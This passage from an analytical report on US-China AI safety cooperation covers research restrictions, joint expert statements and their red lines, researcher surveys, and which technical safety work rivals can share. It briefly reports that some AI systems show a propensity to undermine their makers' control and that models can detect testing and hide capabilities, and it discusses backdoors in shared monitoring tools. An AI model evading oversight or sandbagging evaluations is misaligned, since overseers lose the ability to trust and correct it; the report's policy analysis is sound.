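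Scientists who think about leaving also may not leave. Xie and colleagues used the addresses on papers to count scientists with Chinese surnames who moved from the United States to China. They found 1,062 in 2018 and 1,490 in 2021. That is a rise of 40% in three years, compared with 49% in the three years before, although they describe it as an acceleration after the China Initiative began. The pandemic may have slowed the increase for a time, since more than half of it came in 2021. Still, these figures are weak evidence that the Initiative drove many people out.

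Aghion and colleagues cite another survey, a 2021 poll of 1,949 researchers at leading American universities. Among those who had recently done research involving China, 16% had unexpectedly ended or suspended a collaboration, most often to distance themselves from Chinese colleagues because of the Initiative. That share is large given that the Initiative charged only two dozen academics.

### Russia after February 2022

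CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, worked with Soviet physicists through much of the Cold War. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, CERN's member states suspended Russia's observer status. They let Russia's cooperation agreement expire on 30 November 2024, which ended access for several hundred scientists at Russian institutes. Some kept their access by finding posts in other countries. CERN kept a separate agreement with the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research, an international organisation based in the Russian town of Dubna.

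Germany's main research organisations froze joint projects with Russian state institutions within days of the invasion of Ukraine. MIT left Skoltech, a university near Moscow that it had helped to set up, and the federation of European academies suspended the Russian Academy of Sciences. Most of these measures applied to institutions, so individual scientists could often keep writing papers with Russian colleagues. The American and Russian space agencies also continued to run the International Space Station, which neither could easily operate alone.

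It is hard to say how much research these cuts prevented. Many scientists left Russia at the same time, sanctions made equipment harder to get, and the Russian authorities prosecuted several physicists for treason. Comparing exposed and unexposed scientists would not easily separate these causes. Some losses are easier to identify, such as climate scientists' loss of access to data from Russian Arctic stations, which stations in other countries can't fully replace.

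### The case for restrictions

Supporters of restrictions argue that China has exploited the openness of American science. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party made this case in a report summarised in Financial Express' *What is the SIRA Act*. The committee described researchers who took pay from Chinese institutions or joined Chinese recruitment programmes without telling the American agencies that funded them, sometimes for years. Agencies need this information to check whether someone has promised the same working hours to two employers or has obligations to a foreign government.

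A second argument is about technology transfer. Some Chinese universities do a lot of work for the armed forces, and an American who helps one of them design better sensors may improve Chinese weapons without breaking any law. On this view, taxpayers should not fund such work even if every researcher is honest.

There is good evidence of undisclosed ties. The NIH found many, and in 2021 a jury convicted the Harvard chemist Charles Lieber of lying about his role in a Chinese recruitment programme. Evidence of theft by academics is much weaker. Thorp (2022) wrote in *The China Initiative must end* that the initiative had found very little sign of anyone transferring trade secrets. Thorp, who edits the Science family of journals, was not neutral, but Aghion and colleagues also report that only a small share of the cases involved economic espionage charges.

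This doesn't answer the argument about technology transfer, because prosecutors can't charge anyone for legal joint research. The fall in joint papers doesn't answer it either. ASPI presents that fall as a sign that restrictions are having an effect, but it shows only that the restrictions probably reduced contact, not that they kept anything useful from the Chinese military.

*The Growing Self-Reliance of Chinese Innovation* (Chen and Esposito, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that restrictions can still hold China back much. The study matched scientific phrases in 6.4 million Chinese patents with earlier papers. In 2000, 32% of the matched phrases appeared in papers from the United States and 1% in papers from China. By 2025, the US share had fallen to 17% and the Chinese share had risen to 26%. Among phrases less than ten years old, 46% had first appeared in China and 12% in the United States.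 But a shared phrase doesn't prove that an inventor learned from a paper, and public patents reveal little about secret weapons work. The study therefore weakens the case for broad bans more than the case for avoiding particular military laboratories.

### Rules in 2026

American rules have become much stricter since the China Initiative ended. In a letter dated 8 July 2026, the National Science Foundation (NSF), a major funder of basic research, said it would bar the researchers it funds from collaborating with organisations on American restricted lists. *US-funded researchers barred from working with blacklisted Chinese entities from 2027* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that NSF planned to introduce the ban in fiscal 2027, which began in October. NSF had until then approved such work case by case, according to *US National Science Foundation to ban projects with flagged Chinese institutions* (Quaggin,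 2026).

SEJ's *New NSF Policy Would Ban Most Collaborations With Chinese Scientists* (2026) describes the ban as covering nearly all Chinese research institutions. That may be an exaggeration, but the lists used for the ban name hundreds of them. The Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, for example, has included the AI developers Alibaba and Baidu since June, according to Legal 500's *The Double Helix Bind* (2026). Hu Dingkun objects in *正听丨NSF涉华实体禁令严重损害中美科技合作* (胡, 2026), a commentary in China's official Science and Technology Daily, that several of these lists were meant to control exports or military purchases, not joint research. Hu also expects the ban to discourage work with Chinese institutions that are on no list. The commentary is hardly impartial, but this expectation is consistent with the NIH investigations, which seem to have affected far more people than they targeted.

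Other proposals go further. In May the White House budget office proposed barring federally funded collaboration with entire "countries of concern", including China, according to Global Times' *New US policy seeks to restrict research collaboration with China*. Also in May, members of Congress introduced the Securing Innovation and Research from Adversaries Act, which would extend restrictions like NSF's to all federal agencies. Two more bills introduced in June would deny federal research money to universities that have campuses in China or take foreign funding for sensitive research, as The Tribune's *Bipartisan US legislation targets Chinese access to sensitive university research* reports.

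The rule that could matter most for talks about AI bars the Pentagon from giving research money to any institution that works with Chinese universities on its "1286 list". In October the chairman of the House China committee, John Moolenaar, asked the Pentagon to add 58 more universities, including Tsinghua, according to The Straits Times' *Lawmaker calls for US research funding curbs on more Chinese schools*. Tsinghua wrote a glossary of AI terms with the Brookings Institution. If the Pentagon agreed, an American university with defence contracts would have a strong reason to avoid similar projects, even if they involved no technology.

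The US-China science agreement of 1979 lapsed in August 2024, and the two governments renewed it that December for five years. The new version covers only basic research and excludes critical and emerging technologies, including AI.

China restricts contact too. Its data laws require researchers to get official approval before sending some kinds of data abroad, and in 2023 the country's main academic database cut off foreign access to some of its contents. In 2025 the press reported that Chinese officials had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States. The Quincy Institute's *U.S.–China Scientific Collaboration at a Crossroads* describes growing scientific nationalism in both countries.

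Scientific organisations sometimes go further than the law requires. In 2019 the engineering association IEEE barred employees of the Chinese company Huawei from reviewing papers for its journals, then reversed the decision within days. In March 2026 the NeurIPS conference similarly backed down from a rule on sanctioned institutions. Such mistakes are easy to reverse formally, but the Chinese boycott that followed the NeurIPS rule shows that an apology may come too late to prevent damage to joint research.

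### How contact recovers

Political pressure seems to hinder new research ties more than it damages existing ones. Aghion and colleagues found that after 2018, Chinese researchers became less likely to publish with new American co-authors but 1.5 percentage points more likely to publish with long-standing ones. A crackdown lasting a few years may therefore do little to existing ties but reduce how many scientists have in a decade. Flynn and colleagues found that fewer Chinese students entered American doctoral programmes, which will probably mean fewer co-authors later.

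Nobody has yet shown whether ties recovered after the China Initiative ended. The data in Jia et al. and Aghion et al. stop in 2021. Some officials tried to repair the damage. *Pandora's Box* quotes Monica Bertagnolli, then director of the NIH, acknowledging that government actions had created a "difficult climate" for Asian American and Asian colleagues. But scientists who trusted such reassurances and resumed work with Chinese partners would have faced NSF's ban soon afterwards.

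After the First World War, formal contact resumed quickly once the boycott ended. Two years later, German mathematicians sent the second-largest delegation to their congress. Citations between the two sides recovered more slowly and were still well below their prewar level in 1930. Reconciliation may have been easier because these scientists had belonged to the same scientific community before 1914.

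Talks about shared dangers may survive political ruptures better than ordinary joint research does. In 1980 the US National Academy of Sciences suspended its joint seminars with the Soviet academy after the Soviet government exiled the dissident physicist Andrei Sakharov. The next year, one of the US academy's committees began private meetings with Soviet scientists about arms control. Such meetings need only a few dozen people and no shared laboratory, so they can continue when most other contact has stopped. Participants still need permission to travel, and it helps if some of them already know each other.

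## Joint statements and reports: do Chinese and Western experts agree about AI risk?

Between October 2023 and April 2026, leading AI scientists from China and the West met five times, and each time signed a statement calling for international limits on dangerous AI. The signatories clearly agree about a lot, but it is much less clear that they speak for other AI researchers in their countries, and their statements avoid some of the questions that most divide the two governments.

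### Who meets, and who pays

These meetings are the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Four scientists started them: Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University in Beijing. Bengio and Yao have both won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. The non-profit Safe AI Forum organises the dialogues, usually with a partner such as the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory.

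IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists 24 signatories to the Beijing statement of March 2024. Thirteen came from China and only three worked at American universities. Many of the others worked in Canada or Britain. The statement is therefore better evidence of agreement between China and the West than between China and the United States. The signatories included the chief executive of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI and the head of research at ByteDance. Sam Bowman of Anthropic signed the next two statements, but nobody from OpenAI, Google or DeepSeek signed any of the first four IDAIS statements.

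The oldest of the main channels is an exclusively American and Chinese Track II dialogue on AI and national security, which the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy began in October 2019. According to China Focus, it has held twelve rounds with nearly 40 experts and receives its funding from two private foundations, the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation. Its glossary of AI terms came out in August 2024, and Brookings and the Tsinghua center updated it in January 2026.

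Singapore's government hosts another channel, focused on research. Its 2025 conference produced *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Singapore Conference on AI, 2025), a list of research priorities with 88 signatories from 11 countries. The document "aims to demonstrate substantial consensus", so we should expect it to report some. A second meeting in May 2026 led to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2026), which has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Five of the 14 members of its steering committee work at Chinese institutions. Its contributors include people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as well as Alibaba, Huawei and ByteDance, so it represents the industry much better than IDAIS does.

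The most official of these projects is the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI. Governments asked for the series at the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain, which China attended. Twenty-nine countries, the European Union and two international organisations each nominated someone to the advisory panel for this edition. Yao and Zhang both contributed. But the independent experts who wrote it had full discretion over the content, so a Chinese name on the report doesn't mean that the Chinese government accepts the findings.

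Nobody seems to keep a public count of the Track II channels on AI between the two countries. At least three kinds exist: IDAIS, the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, and dialogues convened by Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, which Singer and Munga (2026) mention on Carnegie's page about the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The number is probably higher, because many such meetings are private. There are also one-off events, such as one in March 2026 where researchers from the Safe AI Forum and scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai compared Chinese and foreign rules for frontier AI.

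### What the scientists asked for

The IDAIS statements are the most useful texts for judging agreement on policy, because they ask governments to do things. Their demands have changed over time:

| Meeting | Main demands | How to enforce them |
|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, England, October 2023 | Red lines for AI systems; a third of AI research budgets for safety | Shut down any system that crosses a line, with all its copies |
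| Beijing, March 2024 | Five specific red lines; registration of the largest models and training runs | Deny access to world markets if a country's rules fail an international audit |
| Venice, September 2024 | Emergency agreements between states; proof from developers that their systems are safe; research on verification | Incentives and penalties, such as loss of market access |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Safety testing before and after release; red lines that others can verify | An international body to coordinate standards and verification |
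| London, April 2026 | Tests for cyberattack and biological capabilities; screening of orders for synthetic DNA | A "legal compact" on cyber capabilities that triggers testing and delays release |

The red lines are in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). According to it, no AI system should:

1. be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance
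2. act to increase its own power and influence unduly
3. substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons
4. be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or similar harm
5. be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could cross one of the other lines

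This is more concrete than most joint statements, but it would still be hard to apply. Suppose a company in Norland, one of the invented rivals from earlier sections, uses an AI system to write nearly all the code for its next model, and an engineer reads a summary and clicks "approve". The company could say it has respected the first line, and a regulator in Sudland could reply that a click isn't "assistance". The 2026 Singapore text reports that developers already use AI to automate major parts of their safety work and oversight, so such a dispute is plausible.

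The other lines have similar gaps. The statement doesn't define "unduly" or "serious", or give a threshold for registration. Read literally, the third line would also stop the American and Chinese governments from using AI to design their own nuclear weapons. The statement doesn't say whether the signatories intended this.

It also doesn't say who would carry out the audit. The scientists wanted international institutions with "enforcement mechanisms", but didn't say whether these institutions would belong to the United Nations, who would run them, or what would happen if the United States or China failed the audit. A threat to close world markets to either country would be hard to carry out.

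The Venice statement, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), gave more detail on procedure. The version in Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* would require developers to demonstrate to their own country's authorities that their systems will not cross the red lines. This is easier for governments to accept than foreign inspectors, but each state would have to trust its rival's regulator. The proposed research on verification was meant to help with that. Futurism complained that the statement was much clearer about remedies than about the risks.

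Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) gives the full text of the London statement in Chinese and English. The statement predicts that within a year, people outside governments with very few resources will have some of the cyberattack capabilities that only states used to have. It asks developers to give trusted defenders early access to powerful models, so the defenders can fix weaknesses before attackers find them. It also says that the United States and China "in particular" have a responsibility to coordinate.

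The London text describes AI systems that can already carry out attacks that once took specialists weeks, which is very close to the fourth red line and may be over it. Yet the statement doesn't mention the red lines or call for the penalties that many of the same people had proposed two years earlier. The Shanghai statement had similarly said that some systems show the "capability and propensity" to undermine their makers' control, which comes close to the fifth line. The scientists may have decided that practical defences were more urgent. But if they don't say when a system has crossed one of their own lines, governments seem unlikely to agree that it has.

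### What the statements leave out

Neither the Beijing nor the London statement discusses how armed forces use AI. The London text avoids the subject by dealing only with "non-state actors", such as terrorists and criminals. The omission can't be due to a lack of opinion among the signatories, because Bengio and Russell also signed a declaration by The Elders, a group of former statesmen and other public figures, which criticises armed forces for putting commercial AI into weapons too early. A separate call for red lines, which Bengio and Hinton signed, gives launching nuclear weapons as an example of what to prohibit, according to eWeek's *200 Experts Demand Global AI Red Lines by 2026*. The call sets governments a deadline of the end of December.

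The text probably left out military use so that scientists from both countries could sign it. Chinese experts do discuss military use elsewhere. In *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters*, Xiao proposes that the two countries explore ways to build confidence over military AI, and the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue is about security. But the security specialists have mostly produced shared definitions, while the demands for limits have come from the computer scientists.

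The two IDAIS statements don't mention American export controls on chips either. The Beijing statement comes closest when it calls for measures to stop the most dangerous technologies from spreading while "ensuring broad access to the benefits". An American official could cite the first half of that sentence to defend the controls, and a Chinese official could cite the second half to criticize them.

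Political speech is missing too, although Chinese regulators treat it as a matter of AI safety. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) quotes a Chinese standard that lists content inciting the "subversion of state power" among the main security risks. An agreement that only required AI to be "safe" would therefore mean different things in the two countries, which is a good reason to prefer specific prohibitions.

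### Comparing national documents

Official documents offer a check on the joint statements because they weren't written to please foreign colleagues. Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) read 30 Chinese and 14 American documents in the original languages for *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*. These included regulations, technical standards, draft laws and company papers. They picked out 430 passages, sorted them by risk and by method of governance, and judged how far the two countries agreed on each.

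They found strong overlap on only two risks: unreliable AI systems, and systems that give users too little information about how they work. Overlap on dangerous capabilities, such as help with making weapons, was moderate. One Chinese draft standard mentioned the use of AI to make chemical or biological weapons, but a later draft left this out. A Chinese government think tank tested models for information about hazardous chemicals, and put this in the same category as gambling and pornography. American documents instead focused on how much an AI system adds to what a weapon-maker could already do.

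The documents also contained some Chinese concern about AI that copies itself or escapes human control, but Americans discussed this far more. Wasil and Durgin found a Chinese standard under which companies should be cautious with models that can deceive people, copy themselves or modify themselves. Because they were looking specifically for statements that acknowledge extreme risks, their examples show that such concern exists in China, but they don't show how common it is.

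The two countries' documents overlapped less on the risks at the centre of the Beijing red lines than on some other risks. They overlapped less on methods of governance than on risks. The countries agreed strongly that AI can help with safety and that officials should consult a range of people, but neither point requires much of anyone. Agreement was moderate on external audits, licensing and testing, and weak on liability and on what companies must disclose.

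Siddiqui and colleagues are less independent of the joint statements than their method suggests. Siddiqui signed the Venice and Shanghai statements and works for the Safe AI Forum, which organises dialogues. The team judged overlap by discussion and did not calculate how often two readers would classify a passage the same way. An organiser of dialogues has some reason to find promising topics for them, so the findings of moderate or weak overlap are more believable than those of strong overlap.

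The comparison is also old. The team collected the documents in April 2024, and much of the American material came from an executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025. Chinese companies may have since moved closer to Western practice. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that Chinese laboratories know about tests for dangerous capabilities but have not systematically adopted them, except for the Shanghai AI Laboratory, whose evaluations increasingly resemble American and British ones.

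### Asking researchers directly

No survey seems to have asked representative samples of AI researchers in the United States and China the same questions about catastrophic risk. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) comes closest, reporting a 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published in leading AI conferences or journals. The median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction was 10% among respondents who had graduated in Asia and 5% among those who had graduated in North America or Europe.

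This suggests that fear of extinction isn't only a Western idea. But "Asia" includes India, Japan and many other countries, and a graduate of a Chinese university may have worked in California for twenty years. Alongside their concern about extinction, the same Asian graduates were slightly more hopeful about very advanced AI, giving a median chance of 15% to an extremely good outcome, against 10% among North Americans.

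The Jamestown Foundation reports an April 2024 survey of 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking University, in which 80% expected AI to do more good than harm. In a 2022 poll of the public, 78% of Chinese respondents but only 35% of Americans saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI. These figures show much greater optimism about AI in China than in the United States, but they don't show that Chinese people would oppose precautions against rare disasters.

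O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues are sceptical of surveys that ask for the probability of extinction, partly because the question directs attention to it (*What are AI researchers worried about?*, 2026). In mid-2024 they asked 4,260 researchers to say in their own words what one thing about AI worried them most. The most common answer was malicious use, named by about 11%. Only about 3% named existential risk, another 4% named the problem of keeping AI aligned with human values or under control, and 0.2% named geopolitics.

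The two surveys are compatible, since someone might put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry more about fake news, which already exists. We can learn little about China from either. About 300 respondents to the second survey worked in China, 8% of those who named their country, but O'Donovan and colleagues don't report their answers separately. The questionnaire was only in English, and fewer than one in ten of those invited replied. AI has also improved so much since 2024 that many respondents may have changed their minds.

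Interviews suggest one disagreement, over whether to expect an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve themselves so quickly that people lose track. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), participants who knew the Chinese research community reported widespread scepticism about this. A professor from China said that companies there mostly want to use AI to make money. But several Europeans were just as sceptical and contrasted their colleagues with people in Silicon Valley. The main division may therefore be between a few American companies and most of the world, rather than between China and the West.

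### Is this an epistemic community?

Haas's definition requires shared values, causal beliefs, standards of proof and a policy aim. The regular signatories of the IDAIS statements come fairly close to meeting it. AI researchers in general do not:

| Element | Regular IDAIS signatories | AI researchers in general |
|---|---|---|
| Values | Shared: preventing catastrophe matters more than winning a race | Probably similar, but most worry more about other harms |
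| Causal beliefs | Mostly shared on misuse and loss of control | Divided, for example on an intelligence explosion |
| Standards of proof | Incomplete | Few common tests, with some convergence |
| Policy aim | Shared in outline: testing, red lines and international oversight | Little evidence |

The agreement is weakest on standards of proof. The Beijing statement puts the burden on developers to show that their systems are safe, through "rigorous empirical evaluations, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs". A company can pass a set of tests this year, but nobody knows how to prove mathematically that a large language model will never deceive its makers. Two scientists could therefore both sign the statement and still disagree about whether any actual model has been shown to be safe. Tests are also becoming less reliable. The 2026 Singapore text warns that models can sometimes tell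 when someone is testing them and may hide what they can do.

The Singapore meetings are useful mainly because they work on this problem. If Chinese and American laboratories came to trust the same tests, they could measure whether a red line had been crossed. As the text from the meetings points out, a common research agenda is easy to agree on because it puts the parties at little or no competitive disadvantage, though some safety research might help a rival more than other safety research would.

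Outsiders can use the London forecast to apply Haas's practical test, which is whether experts would give up a causal belief if the evidence went against it. By April 2027 it should be fairly clear whether people with few resources can mount attacks that once required a state. If they can't, and the next statement repeats the warning with a later date, the group will look more like a lobby.

### Participants select themselves

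A small group of willing scientists can agree even if most of their colleagues don't. Suppose Norland and Sudland each have 10,000 AI researchers, and only 3% in each country regard extinction as the greatest danger. An organiser could still choose from 300 like-minded people on each side, far more than a meeting needs. Their statement would be sincere and unanimous, but readers would learn almost nothing from it about the views of the other 9,700 researchers in each country.

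The joint statements probably overrepresent experts who take AI risk seriously. Bengio, Russell and Yao signed all four of the statements from 2023 to 2025. According to China Focus, foundations committed to AI safety pay for most of this work, and they naturally support such experts. The statements are therefore weak evidence that Chinese and Western experts in general agree.

However, experts may not need to be representative to have influence. The Soviet scientists at Pugwash weren't a random sample of Soviet physicists, and some of them still changed their minds about missile defence. A government looking for advice will ask a few people it respects, and Yao, the only Turing Award winner in China, is an obvious choice. The larger problem is that governments may also listen to advisers with different priorities. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports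 that when the United Nations consulted on AI governance in 2026, governments were the only group to put help with building AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first.

### Experts close to the Chinese state

Western participants also have to ask whether their Chinese colleagues are free to say what they think. The main example is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which began in February 2025 as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain and the United States. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes the association, drawing on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese documents.

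Singer and colleagues describe the association as a network of existing bodies that mainly represents China abroad. It does not test models itself, although some of its members do. Its leading figures include Yao, the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying, and Xue Lan, a Tsinghua professor who advises China's cabinet. All three have signed IDAIS statements. The members include research centres under the industry ministry, one of which also works for the arms industry. The association's leaders say it has the government's support. Singer and colleagues find this claim credible and think the government backed the association mainly because it wanted a place in international discussions, but the association's exact relationship to the state is unclear.

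That is a good reason for caution, because the government can look cooperative by letting respected scientists sign statements that commit it to nothing. But there is some evidence that the Chinese signatories mean what they sign. According to Singer and colleagues, a small group of Chinese scientists began to worry about AI safety in the late 2010s, years before the association existed. Some also raise the subject at home. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* collects Chinese-language statements by three prominent scientists, including the heads of state-backed laboratories in Beijing and Shanghai.

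The London statement is probably the best evidence of the Chinese signatories' independence from their government. It says that delaying a release may be especially important for powerful open-weight models, which anyone can download and nobody can recall. Chinese companies publish many such models, and in 2023 the Chinese government called for making AI available to the public "under open-source terms". Yao and Zhang did not openly contradict their government by signing, since a delay isn't a ban, but someone who only wanted to repeat the official position would probably not have signed it.

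Closeness to the state also gives these experts a route to policymakers that many of their Western colleagues lack. Singer and colleagues write that academics are among the main channels through which policy ideas reach Chinese leaders, and that a speech by Xi suggests the association's founders may have influenced his thinking. In Washington, according to China Focus, the researchers who attend Track II dialogues and the analysts who brief Congress on AI are largely separate groups. American professors are free to agree with Chinese colleagues about almost anything, but they may have trouble getting officials to listen.

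## Technical analysis: what rivals can work on without strengthening each other

American and Chinese scientists who agree that an AI danger is real may still find it hard to address together, because much of what makes an AI system safer also makes it more useful, including to an army or an intelligence service. Governments therefore have a reason to worry that a joint project will give a rival's scientists dual-use knowledge, which serves safety but can also add to dangerous capabilities.

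### How safety knowledge turns into capability

RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), a commentary from an American think tank, gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training then makes highly rated answers more likely. A company can use this method to stop a model from helping poisoners, but also to make it repeat a party line. Other safety work is also easy to repurpose. A test that measures how well a model attacks computer networks can help a developer train it to attack better. Interpretability research, the study of what happens inside a model, has occasionally led to more efficient designs. The new designs are no safer, but they help developers who are short of chips, such as Chinese companies under American export controls.

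Safer systems may also get more use. RAND compares safety technology to seatbelts and brakes, which can encourage people to drive faster. Suppose Norland, one of the two invented rivals from earlier sections, shows Sudland how to make an accident a quarter less likely each time Sudland's armed forces use an AI system. If Sudland then uses the system a third more often, the expected number of accidents is unchanged (0.75 × 1.33 ≈ 1). If use grows by more than that, the expected number rises, even though Norland's advice was sound.

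Guest and Williams (2024) warn in *Topics for track IIs* that even without sharing any methods, experts may reveal how advanced their country's systems are, for example by mentioning what its companies are investing in. A rival could then target a weakness, or act more boldly because it knows what it faces. It is unclear whether such disclosures also make a race more dangerous. They do in one formal model that Guest and Williams cite, but in a newer one they do so only if a small lead greatly raises the chance of winning.

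This matters less if the rival would soon make the same discoveries anyway. RAND accepts that Chinese researchers probably would, but argues that a lead of even a few months could be important if AI progress becomes much faster.

### Four risks in four areas of research

The most systematic attempt to sort safer topics from riskier ones is by Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*. They consider four risks of working with a rival:

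- The work could advance the most capable AI systems everywhere.
- It could improve the rival's AI relative to one's own.
- It could expose secrets about other sensitive technology, such as the weak points of a country's computer networks.
- It could give a partner the chance to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor (a secret way in) in jointly written software.

They apply these to four areas. Verification mechanisms check claims about an AI system or the computers used to build or run it. Protocols are agreed procedures for tasks such as reporting an incident or deciding when a model is too risky. Infrastructure means shared computers and research software. Evaluations test what a model can do and how safe it is.

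| Area | Advances AI everywhere | Helps the rival's AI | Exposes other secrets | Gives a chance to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Unlikely in most cases | Often avoidable | Possible, especially about chips and data centres | Possible through backdoors |
| Protocols | Very unlikely | Minimal | Avoidable by choosing the topic | No direct access to systems, but a state may bend standards in its favour |
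| Infrastructure | Possible, though perhaps by little | Possible, but easier to notice on a shared system | Possible if it builds on national systems | Considerable, through misuse or tampering |
| Evaluations | Unlikely, except indirectly | Serious for some testing techniques | Serious for topics such as cyberattacks | Depends on whether partners get access to models |

Bucknall and colleagues judge verification and protocols to be the less challenging areas. Verification is easier mainly because it can be limited to confirming facts that both sides already know or have agreed to reveal. Protocols are easier because they record existing knowledge, but sharing only what everyone knows won't make anybody's systems much safer. A protocol may still help by making two countries' rules comparable, for example if both define an "AI incident" in the same way.

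### A favoured topic: measuring computing power

Suppose that Norland and Sudland promise to tell each other before training any model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. An inspector could estimate the total from the equipment:

calculations = number of chips × top speed of each chip × share of that speed in use × time

If a data centre runs 100,000 chips for 90 days, and each chip can do 10¹⁵ calculations a second but works at 40% of that speed, the total is about 3 × 10²⁶ calculations. The inspector can tell that this is over the limit without seeing the model.

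A better way to measure computing power probably won't make any model more capable. It also doesn't have to help the rival, if the two countries agree in advance what the measuring device will report. Bucknall and colleagues compare this to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let foreign aircraft observe their territory, but only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution.

Secrets are harder to protect because engineers may need to know a lot about a chip to build a device that monitors it, and inspectors could notice how a data centre is guarded. Some proposed devices would avoid part of this problem by working independently of the chip's design. A partner could also hide a flaw in the device and use it later to cheat. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in public and paying outsiders to find the flaws.

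Fear of backdoors is already common on both sides. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, reports that China's national vulnerability database identified what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and that Alibaba then banned the model internally. This fear is a reason to build monitoring tools together, as American and Soviet scientists did with seismic stations, because each side is more likely to trust an instrument it helped design. But reliable methods for measuring AI computing hardly exist yet, and they would have to withstand physical tampering.

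### An unfavoured topic: testing for dangerous abilities

Tests of whether a model can help somebody make a weapon or attack a computer network are much worse candidates for joint work between rivals. Measuring an ability doesn't directly increase it, but developers may treat a difficult test as a target to beat.

The larger problem is that to find the most a model can do, testers have to look for techniques that improve its performance. Telling models to "think step by step", for example, made them significantly better at many tasks. A laboratory in Sudland that learned Norland's techniques could use them to improve its own models' performance. It could also use the test scores as a guide while training a model to be dangerous.

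The test questions may contain secrets too, because a realistic test of cyberattacks draws on knowledge of real weaknesses. If the two countries run the tests together, each may also have to give the other privileged access to its models.

These objections don't apply to every test. Rivals could compare ways of detecting false or biased answers, or study why test results are often unreliable. Guest and Williams also consider it fairly safe to share details of tests for abilities that would help an AI system evade human oversight. They say the same of some safety methods that add little capability, such as ways to detect abnormal behavior.

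Unfortunately, the more dangerous tests may be the most useful ones to share. *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* (Kimmel, September 2026) describes a poll of seven former American officials and six people involved in unofficial dialogues or AI safety. They rated twelve topics for government talks by feasibility and value. The topics with the best combined scores included AI-enabled chemical, biological and nuclear threats, controls on models to prevent biological misuse, and the risks from non-state actors. The respondents were only thirteen of Kimmel's contacts and their acquaintances, but their answers suggest that governments may most want to discuss the subjects whose details are hardest to share.

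The ranking by Bucknall and colleagues is expert judgement too. They reasoned from examples and did not measure any of the four risks. They also did not compare the benefits of the areas, and they say they did not aim to identify the best areas definitively. None of the 22 contributors listed a Chinese institution, so the ranking may not reflect what worries China most. As organisers of dialogues, Siddiqui and Bengio also had some reason to find topics that look safe.

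Researchers could test part of the ranking by training two copies of a model, one with a safety method and one without, and comparing how well they do ordinary tasks. This would show how much capability the safety method adds, but not what scientists might give away in a meeting.

### Locks on nuclear weapons

In the early 1960s the United States shared basic designs for permissive action links with the Soviet Union to help make its rival's nuclear weapons safer. These coded locks stop people from using a nuclear weapon without authorisation. The United States had a selfish reason to help, because a Soviet officer who fired a missile without orders could have started a war that destroyed both countries.

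Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, examined this decision in *Keep your enemies safer* (2024). Bucknall and colleagues, who cite the article, say the sharing happened because it obviously benefited both sides and because the early locks were simple enough for Americans to explain without revealing sensitive information about their weapons.

RAND gives more credit to earlier contact between experts, but there had been little by then. Pugwash was only a few years old, and scientists were still trying to set up the smaller American-Soviet group on arms control.

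Ding's argument about contact applies better to complicated technology than to a simple lock, which needs much less contact. The know-how behind an advanced safety system is hard to write down, so specialists have to work closely with the people they are helping while keeping other secrets. They can do this more easily if they already know and trust each other.

The United States later refused to share the locks with China. Hecker (2026), who directed the American nuclear weapons laboratory Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997, recounts the refusal in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*. In 1982 Harold Agnew, a former director of the laboratory, visited China's nuclear test site as a private citizen, and Chinese specialists asked him for help with the locks. Agnew took the request to Washington, where Energy Department officials said the Nuclear Non-Proliferation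 Treaty did not allow it. Agnew thought the refusal was very short-sighted.

The legal reason looks rather weak. The treaty bars nuclear powers from handing over nuclear weapons or control of them, and from helping other countries acquire them. But China already had nuclear weapons, had tested one before the treaty's 1967 cut-off, and was asking for a lock.

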